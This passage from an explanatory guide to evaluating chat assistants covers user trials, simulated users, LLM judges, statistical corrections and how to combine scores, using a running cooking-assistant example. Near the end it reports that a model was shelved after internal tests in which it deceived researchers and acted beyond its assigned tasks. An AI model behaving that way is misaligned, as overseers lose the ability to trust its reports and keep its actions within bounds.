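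Missing information explains part of the drop between the first two rows. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The researchers could recognise these omissions because they had the scenarios, but a rater with only the transcript could not have.

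The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same way. GPT-4o told one that they might have a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. It told the other, who wrote of a sudden headache that was the "worst" ever, to go to the emergency room. Bean told the newspaper that very small differences in wording make very big differences.

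Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, participants named one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of these were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

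People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people with a chatbot had. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so. The groups did equally well at choosing a course of action. About 43 per cent of all answers were correct, compared with the 20 per cent that random guessing would give.

The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, and the chatbots made no measurable difference to whether users chose the right one. The models were also much weaker at this part of the task. Alone, they chose the right course only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, so even users who followed their advice perfectly would have gained only about 13 percentage points.

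Participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully, but may be too frightened or unwell to do so. Real patients must also notice their own symptoms, whereas these participants had a written description.

Bean and colleagues preregistered the trial, but a technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants and change the stopping rule. Another 101 people dropped out after learning which group they were in. Each group lost between 20 and 30 people this way, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

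Two tests without human participants failed to predict how well real participants did. One used 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while participants using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. In the other test, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real participants did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The scenarios in which simulated patients named relevant conditions most often were not the ones in which real participants did well.

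### Newer models and real patients

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. More medical knowledge would do little to reduce the losses in conversation, since the old models already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when given all the facts. A newer model could help more by asking for missing facts and making its main advice hard to overlook.

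Google has tested a chatbot that asks patients about their medical history. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging, but the study took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better than they would have with a paper form.

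An experiment from August 2026 did find a benefit, though for physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with support from a language model. Their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title states, the model made physicians more accurate, but they also relied on it when they should not have. Members of the public have less knowledge to help them catch errors, so they might gain less or be misled more often.

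The cooking team could use this design by planting a harmless mistake in some replies, such as a shopping total that is too low, and counting how many users notice. The team should tell participants about the mistakes afterwards.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that researchers should recruit people before they fall ill and have them record their symptoms and the care they seek, so that participants don't have to imagine being ill. Studies of written cases, or of people already at a clinic, miss people deciding at home whether to seek help. The cooking team should likewise recruit people before they start planning dinner, because those who have already chosen a dish will ask different questions.

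### Exam questions with and without a user

Chatbots can help people considerably when the task is clear. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. In the preregistered main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They could ask the chatbot anything and earned ten cents for each right answer on top of a fixed payment.

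Some of them, chosen at random, had to answer each question themselves before using the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers but changed 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, a person who began with 50 right answers out of 100 would end with about 72. Some of this gain could come from having a second try.

A model's accuracy without a user was a poor guide to how accurate people were when they used it. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two was only about 0.45, but it would have been around 0.9 if users had reproduced the model's performance. Without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. But GPT-4o's users were only 9 points more accurate than Llama's when they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points more accurate when they answered on their own first.

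The gap shrank partly because users often failed to get GPT-4o's best answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user answered wrongly even though GPT-4o had answered the full question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, a wrong one in 21 per cent and no clear answer in the rest. Many users had asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number needed for a calculation. Users also narrowed the gap by catching some of the chatbots' mistakes, especially Llama's.

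Only 34 per cent of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o itself classified the conversations.

The cooking team may therefore find a clear difference between A and B on carefully written test requests but almost none among real users, who write "something cheap for sat, 6 ppl" and forget to mention the allergy.

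### Simulated users at their best

Studies like these are expensive and slow, so many teams have a language model play the user. The best evidence for doing so is *SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025). They paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine models, for mathematics tutoring or help writing a document, and to rate each assistant from 1 to 10. They then had GPT-4o play the users in similar conversations and rate the assistants.

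GPT-4o was polite and wordy when given simple instructions to reason and act like a user. Its messages to the maths tutor averaged about 90 words, while people's averaged about 16. The researchers then gave it a profile drawn from each real user's conversation, which described traits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification. For documents, the profile also covered what the person wanted the text to be like.

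The profiles raised the rank correlation between the simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

These profiles came from real conversations, so a team that wants them still needs some real users. The correlations also compare groups of conversations across nine models of very different quality. For document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the models except two weak ones, which could account for much of the correlation. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulator to rate how well 18 assistants worked with users on documents, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10, and the other scored 5.57. With a simulated user like this, the team could detect that version B is badly broken, but could easily miss a modest difference between A and B.

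Training a simulator on real conversations can also make it more realistic. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on what people had written about 237 of the study's questions, then tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well three methods predicted real users' accuracy on each test question.

| Method | Correlation for GPT-4o's users | Correlation for Llama's users |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model alone, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
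| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated user made too few mistakes, and its results were less informative than a test with no user. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but for Llama the fine-tuned simulator was only slightly better than testing the model alone, which needs no training conversations.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

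Simulated users tend to make an assistant's job too easy. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects and gave seven simulators the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when prompted to act as a human user, and 2,102 when also given a persona that fit the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes.

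The simulated users generally revealed more about their relationships, past and plans than real people did, and gave much more positive feedback. In the cooking test, such a user might mention the broken oven, the £15 budget and the vegetarian guest in the first message, then thank version B warmly for whatever it suggests. B would then never have to ask a question or recover from a complaint.

Adding a persona made GPT-5.2's disclosures even less realistic. On a scale where 0 means that simulated and real users revealed the same kinds of information equally often, its distance from real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5. Profiles helped in SimulatorArena, but each of those described how a real person had behaved. These personas were invented to suit the task, and a model told to play someone who has just learned they have diabetes will probably mention it.

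UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real people in its feedback and disclosures. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. It wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users could make assistants look better than they are. Their study did not compare assistants' scores between real and simulated users. The medical trial did, and its simulated patients were far more successful than the real ones.

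*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) compares six simulators on 351 real sessions. In these sessions, people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs, so the results may not fully apply to ordinary chat. The researchers gave each simulator three scores out of 100. The first measures how closely its ranking of nine agents matches the ranking based on real users' reactions, the second how closely simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and the third how well each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

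| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| The team's own, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| The team's own, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three scores. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to ranking the agents as real users did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the simulator based on Sonnet 5. A gap of four pairs among nine agents is weak evidence that one simulator is better. One language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its errors could have made the rankings look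 more alike.

A simulated user can write realistic messages and still judge results poorly. One asked two agents for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent made the images, while the other only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Another simulated user dropped its requirement for an 8K image and accepted a much smaller one, although the real user had repeated that requirement several times.

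Zhou and colleagues also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or favour one agent. Four earlier sets of checks each caught between zero and six of the faults. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

The cooking team could try a small version of this test by telling its simulated users to accept any menu, whatever it costs, and running the evaluation again. If version B's score for meeting the budget stays the same or goes up, the score depends too much on the simulated user's approval, and the team should check the prices itself.

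Simulated users are also a convenient way to test which people an assistant suits. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 806 tasks in six fields, from health to travel, with several simulated users for each task. In five of the fields, conversations about the same task began with the same request and first reply, so they could differ only after that. Models that did a task well did not always meet each user's needs. The cooking team could test one dinner request with two simulated cooks, one who wants five ideas and one who wants a single quick recipe. If B seems to annoy the second cook, the team should check this with real people who share that preference.

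### Effects that take weeks

Some effects of an assistant, such as lost skills or loneliness, appear only after repeated use. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients for four weeks as they used language models while seeking care. Such a study can show how people's habits develop. But this one did not assign people at random, so it can't separate the assistant's effects from those of the illness or of whatever led someone to use the assistant often.

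*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the same length. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people.

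That finding doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the trial randomised the type of chatbot and the subject of conversation but not the amount of use. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot less. A comparison with people who had no chatbot would also show whether loneliness changed over the month for other reasons.

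Researchers can measure reliance more easily if they take the assistant away at the end. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent lower on an exam that they took without help. If the researchers had measured only the practice problems, the ordinary chatbot would have looked like a success. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

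A student uses an assistant to learn, but a cook may not mind losing a skill that the assistant can always supply. The cooking team should decide in advance whether reliance counts as a harm. It could end its study by asking people to plan one dinner without help, then report the result separately from how well they ate during the study. Ratings of how much people enjoy using the assistant would not show whether they had come to rely on it, partly because flattery raises the ratings.

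### A user study of versions A and B

None of the trials above tested whether more varied replies help users. Doshi and Hauser came closer in *Generative AI enhances creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), where they randomly assigned writers to get no ideas from a language model, one idea, or up to five. A test of variety should instead offer every writer the same number of ideas and change how much those ideas differ.

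For the cooking team, the simplest such test would have both versions offer three dishes when someone asks for ideas. The team would randomly assign whole households, rather than individuals, to A, B or their usual way of planning meals, so that people who share a kitchen don't use different versions. Each household would plan at least one dinner a week for four weeks. A single evening would miss much of the possible benefit, because users won't be tired of A's chilli the first time they see it.

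The main outcome could be the share of planned dinners that people cook and that meet the needs they listed beforehand, including allergies, budget and equipment. To see whether variety matters, the team would also record how long people take to choose, whether they cook something new to them and whether they repeat a dish. A larger, more varied set of options could help people find a dish they like, or make them take too long to decide.

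The team should also measure variety across households, which no single user can see. Suppose 100 households using A each report one dinner: 60 cook chilli, and 10 cook each of four other dishes. The effective number of dishes is about 3.4. If B's households split evenly among ten dishes, the effective number is 10. B's replies could be this varied but the dinners less so, if most people pick the most familiar of the three suggestions.

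Each version has only one such number, so the team can't calculate an ordinary average and margin of error across households. It can instead use a permutation test, in which a computer shuffles the labels A and B among the households thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

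Finally, the team should look for harm where users need one correct answer. In the final week, it could ask everyone what temperature makes chicken safe to eat and where they learned it, then check whether the answers vary more among B's households than A's.

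## Combining the scores and reaching a verdict

The team has now scored versions A and B for diversity, coherence, helpfulness and safety, partly with people but mostly with an LLM judge. Before choosing a version, it has to decide how far to trust the judge on each dimension, and what to do if A scores better on some dimensions and B on others.

### When a judge can stand in for a rater

A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and a rater may be good or bad, depending on how well raters agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual people. Suppose three trained raters have each marked the same 100 conversations as coherent or not. The test has five steps:

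1. Leave out the first rater. For each conversation, find the share of the other two raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the first rater.
2. Let ρ_judge be the proportion of conversations in which the judge's share is at least as high as the first rater's, and ρ_rater the proportion in which the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly higher than ρ_rater − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
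4. Do the same for the other two raters, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

If the judge and the first rater tie on 88 conversations, the judge does better on 5, and the rater does better on 7, then ρ_judge is 0.93 and ρ_rater is 0.95. The judge is slightly worse, but with ε at 0.15, ρ_judge only has to be significantly above 0.80, which it easily is.

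Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. When they varied ε for four models, nearly all of the models passed on every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. Because the choice of ε can decide the result, the team should make it before seeing the results. It may want a smaller ε for safety, where mistakes can be serious, even though experts are expensive.

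The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With simple instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. With four scored examples added to the prompt, two models passed on a ninth, a set of rated summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose between two chatbot conversations, which is the task most like comparing A with B.

Results also varied by the quality being rated. One dataset rated ten qualities of the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. Every judge model passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed for each of five other qualities, and none passed for the remaining four. A judge that passes for coherence therefore still needs a separate test for helpfulness.

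### Judges that pass by missing rare faults

Suppose 2 of the 100 conversations are unsafe, and all three raters mark both as unsafe. A judge that labels every conversation safe does worse than each rater on only those two. This is well within the allowance, so the judge passes.

Something similar happened with the rated summaries. People gave 89 per cent of them the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a weak model whose scores were also skewed towards the top mark, passed on factual consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12. The stronger models gave far fewer top marks. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

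*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from some of the same researchers, corrects for chance agreement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how far agreement falls. The judge passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the samples, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the original disagreement. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04. In the safety example, agreement would fall from 1 to about 0.5, and the judge would fail.

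This test also works when different people label different items, as is usual with crowd workers. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues checked the test on photographs with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35.3 per cent of 201 pairings when told to reason step by step, and in 47.3 per cent when each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best for it. Some of that rise may be luck, since more attempts give more chances to pass. Eleven of the 18 models were small open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its best prompt, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

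Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. If the raters barely agree about which dinner conversation is better, the team should improve the question before it considers replacing any of them.

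### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A judge that passes is about as good as one more rater, but it may still make different errors on A and B. Suppose it rates 90 per cent of each version's conversations as coherent, so the two versions tie. People also rate 90 per cent of A's conversations as coherent but only 82 per cent of B's, perhaps because the judge overrates B's longer replies.

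Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how large such errors can be. A judge that agrees with people on 88 per cent of conversations can score a version up to 12 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could put two versions that are almost 24 points apart in the wrong order.

Prediction-powered inference is a method that uses a small human sample to estimate the judge's error and remove it:

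estimate = (judge's average on N conversations) + (average of human label − judge's label on n other conversations).

The judge has scored 2,000 of B's conversations and rated 90 per cent of them coherent. The team draws another 200 at random, and both the judge and people label them.

| | People say coherent | People say not coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says coherent | 160 | 20 |
| Judge says not coherent | 4 | 16 |

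On these 200, the judge says 90 per cent and people say 82 per cent, so the estimate is 0.90 + (0.82 − 0.90) = 0.82. Its variance is

Var(judge's label)/N + Var(human label − judge's label)/n = 0.09/2,000 + 0.1136/200 ≈ 0.000613.

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or 4.9 points. The 200 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 5.3 points. Human labels alone would reach 4.9 points with about 240 labels, so the judge's 2,000 scores add as much precision as about 40 more human labels.

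This version of the formula gives the judge's scores full weight. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that mixes the corrected estimate with the plain human average, using the weight that minimizes the variance. Here the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to 4.6 points, so the judge improves precision as much as about 70 extra human labels would. If the judge's scores are useless, the best weight is zero and the team relies on its human labels alone.

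The human sample has to be random and come from the version the team is scoring. In this example, the judge's error on A is zero, so using A's labels to correct B would leave B at 90 per cent. With 200 human labels for A as well, the team would find that B is 8 points less coherent, with a margin of about 6.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table also shows that this judge accepts 20 of the 36 conversations that people found incoherent, even though it agrees with people on 88 per cent of conversations overall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another correction, which uses the judge's true and false positive rates to calculate the estimate. Here the false positive rate comes from only 36 conversations, so it is very uncertain.

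*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning. On average, both came closer to a reference result than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between the four datasets.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings for yes-or-no scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, n randomly chosen human labels can become worth at most

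n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many conversations the judge scores. This holds for every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box. In the coherence example ρ² is about 0.29, so the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 281.

The main result is that a judge can at best double the value of the human labels if it agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the assistant succeeds. This limit applies, for example, if people find 98 per cent of an assistant's conversations safe and the judge agrees with people on 97.6 per cent.

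The actual saving can be much smaller. The earlier safety judge, which agreed with people this often but missed 12 of 20 unsafe conversations, has a ρ² of about 0.15, so its scores could be worth at most 18 per cent more labels. The factor of two doesn't apply to the coherence judge, because its 88 per cent agreement is higher than B's score of 82 per cent. There, the judge's weak correlation with people limits the saving.

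In experiments, the savings rarely exceeded a factor of two. With GPT-4 as the judge, they stayed below that level for all six models on MT-Bench. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings from yes-or-no scores exceeded it only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no increased the savings somewhat.

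Stronger judges may correlate better with people's ratings, but assistants are improving too, and as their failures become rarer, a judge has to be more accurate to be useful. Judges are most promising for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, adding up the prices on a shopping list is easier than planning a dinner for six on £15, so a judge with a price list could replace many human labels.

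### Adding the dimensions together

Suppose the corrected scores, all out of 100, are as follows.

| Dimension | Version A | Version B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 30 | 70 | +40 |
| Coherence | 90 | 82 | −8 |
| Helpfulness | 78 | 77 | −1 |
| Safety | 99 | 96 | −3 |
| Average | 74.25 | 81.25 | +7 |

B has the higher average even though it is worse on all three dimensions other than diversity. If those three are weighted equally, B wins whenever diversity gets more than one-eleventh of the total weight.

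The result also depends on the scale used to measure diversity. A coherence score of 82 means that 82 conversations in 100 were coherent, but a diversity score of 70 has no such meaning. If the team had used a distance measure that spans half the range, the diversity scores would be 15 and 35, and B's lead on the average would shrink from 7 points to 2.

Rescaling every dimension to the same spread doesn't solve this. With only two versions, it makes every gap the same size, so A's 1-point lead on helpfulness would count as much as B's 40-point lead on diversity, and A would win by three dimensions to one.

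A weighted sum makes sense only if the team would accept the trades it implies. With equal weights, a 3-point gain in diversity makes up for a 3-point loss in safety. Over 10,000 conversations, that loss is 300 more unsafe ones. The team might reasonably give up some coherence for diversity, but few people would give up safety for it.

The alternative is to publish a profile, which gives all four scores with their margins of error and no total. Readers can then apply their own priorities. A profile is enough to decide between versions when one is at least as good on every score. That isn't the case here, so the team still has to choose.

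### Weights from user satisfaction

Developers can also estimate the weights from users' ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed this in *PARADISE* (1997) for telephone systems that answered questions about topics such as train times. They compare a cautious system that confirms each detail separately with a brisk one that confirms details while asking its next question. Sample calls about a train from Turin to Milan took 23 utterances with the cautious system and 10 with the brisk one.

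For illustration, they invented results for 100 calls with each system. The cautious one ended with 79.5 per cent of the details right, such as the departure city, and the brisk one with 59 per cent. After correction for chance, that gives kappas of 0.777 and 0.555. Which system is better depends on how much callers mind a longer conversation. PARADISE combines success and cost in one formula:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ).

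Here κ is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or corrections, and N puts every measure on a common scale. Users rate their satisfaction after real calls, and linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict those ratings.

The method's main weakness is that it gives weight only to what satisfies users. A user who doesn't know that a salad is unsafe is as satisfied with it as with a safe one, so safety could get a weight near zero, while flattery could get a positive one. Even if users noticed every danger, the weight for safety would be hard to estimate by regression, because 200 conversations with version A would include only about two unsafe ones. Regression also can't give a weight to the diversity score in the table, because that score describes many replies to one request and has no value for a single conversation.

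The formula also assumes that a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that real satisfaction data might not fit this assumption. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič raise further problems, including how to choose the measures for the regression and how rescaling affects its accuracy.

Weights learned from one set of conversations may not suit another. In a related approach, Elizabeth and colleagues trained regression models to predict human scores directly from the text of a conversation. The predictions correlated well with human scores on the development conversations, but less well on the competition's test set, where people had used different ranges of scores. The cooking team could still use PARADISE for trade-offs that users notice, such as whether an extra question about equipment is worth the delay.

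### Minimum standards

Some failures are so serious that no gain elsewhere should make up for them. The team can set a minimum score for each dimension where such failures occur and compare only the versions that meet every minimum. With a safety minimum of 98, A passes and B fails, regardless of B's average. The team should keep A for now and try to make B safer without losing its variety.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to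 follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In a weighted average, the gain in ability could have outweighed these faults.

A minimum needs a rule for handling uncertainty. If B's 96 per cent comes from 200 conversations, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so B's true rate could be just above 98. For safety, the team should require good evidence that a version meets the standard, not just a lack of evidence that it fails.

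One strict rule is to pass a version only if people find no unsafe conversations among 149. A version that is only 98 per cent safe would then pass less than 5 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent safe would pass only 22 per cent of the time, so the rule would usually reject A. With 1,000 conversations, the team could allow up to 12 unsafe ones with about the same risk of passing a version that is only 98 per cent safe. A version as safe as A would then pass about 79 per cent of the time.

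The exact minimum is always partly arbitrary, since 97.9 per cent is hardly worse than 98. The team should therefore set it before testing and base it on the harm it would tolerate, such as 20 unsafe conversations in 1,000. The team should also set few minimums, because a good version with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41 per cent chance of passing them all.

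### Dividing a limited budget

Money should go first to measurements that could change the decision, such as safety, since a failure there rules a version out. Confirming the 1-point gap in helpfulness would be a poor use of money because it would take about 27,000 conversations from each version.

LLM judges don't always save money, even though each score is cheap. Suppose a coherence label costs $2 from a person and 10 cents from the judge. The judge's 2,200 scores in the earlier example would cost $220, but even with the best weight they replace only about 70 human labels, which would cost $140. Clinicians in Rwanda received $9.17 for each reply they rated. At that rate, 70 labels would cost about $640, and the judge would save money. Even when human raters are cheap, a judge is useful for checking every training run and for finding bad conversations that people should read.

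With $10,000, the team could spend the money in this order:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| The judge scores 1,000 conversations per version on three dimensions, at 10 cents a score | $600 |
| People score 200 conversations per version for coherence, and two more raters score 100 of them so that the team can test the judge, at $2 a score | $1,200 |
| Trained raters check up to 1,000 conversations per version for safety, at $3 each | About $4,000 |
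| User study | About $4,200 |

The safety check costs less than the full $6,000 because the team can stop as soon as a version has 13 unsafe conversations, which is too many to pass. If B is 96 per cent safe, it will reach that number after about 325 conversations on average. The team should then hold off on spending the user-study money until it has a safer version of B.

At $20 a person, $4,200 pays for about 200 people. Testing each of two versions with half of them would give the team an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in successful dinners from 60 to 78 per cent, but a much lower chance of detecting a smaller gain. If the team expects a modest benefit, it may learn more by watching 30 people cook with each version. More machine scores would not replace testing with people, as the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed.

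### What the team should disclose

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a different reasonable choice would have reversed the result. For the judge, the team should name the exact model and publish the rubric, the final prompt and the number of prompts it tried. It should also say whether the judge or the reward model was used to train B. For diversity, it should give the metric, the number of replies per request and the sampling temperature.

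Calderon and colleagues recommend describing the raters' expertise, training and instructions, and reporting how well they agreed. Otherwise, a team could make its judge look good by comparing it with careless raters. The team should also explain its choice of ε and state how many of the raters the judge beat. Publishing the individual labels, where privacy allows, lets others repeat the analysis.

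The team should report each corrected score beside the original. For coherence, it might write that B scored 82 per cent, plus or minus 4.9 points, using labels from both people and the judge, and 90 per cent using the judge's labels alone. It should add that the corrected score is based on 200 conversations with human labels and 2,000 with only the judge's. It should also report every dimension it measured, including those on which B lost.

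Finally, the team should publish its weights and minimums and the date it set them, so that readers can tell whether it chose the safety minimum of 98 after seeing that A had 99 and B had 96.
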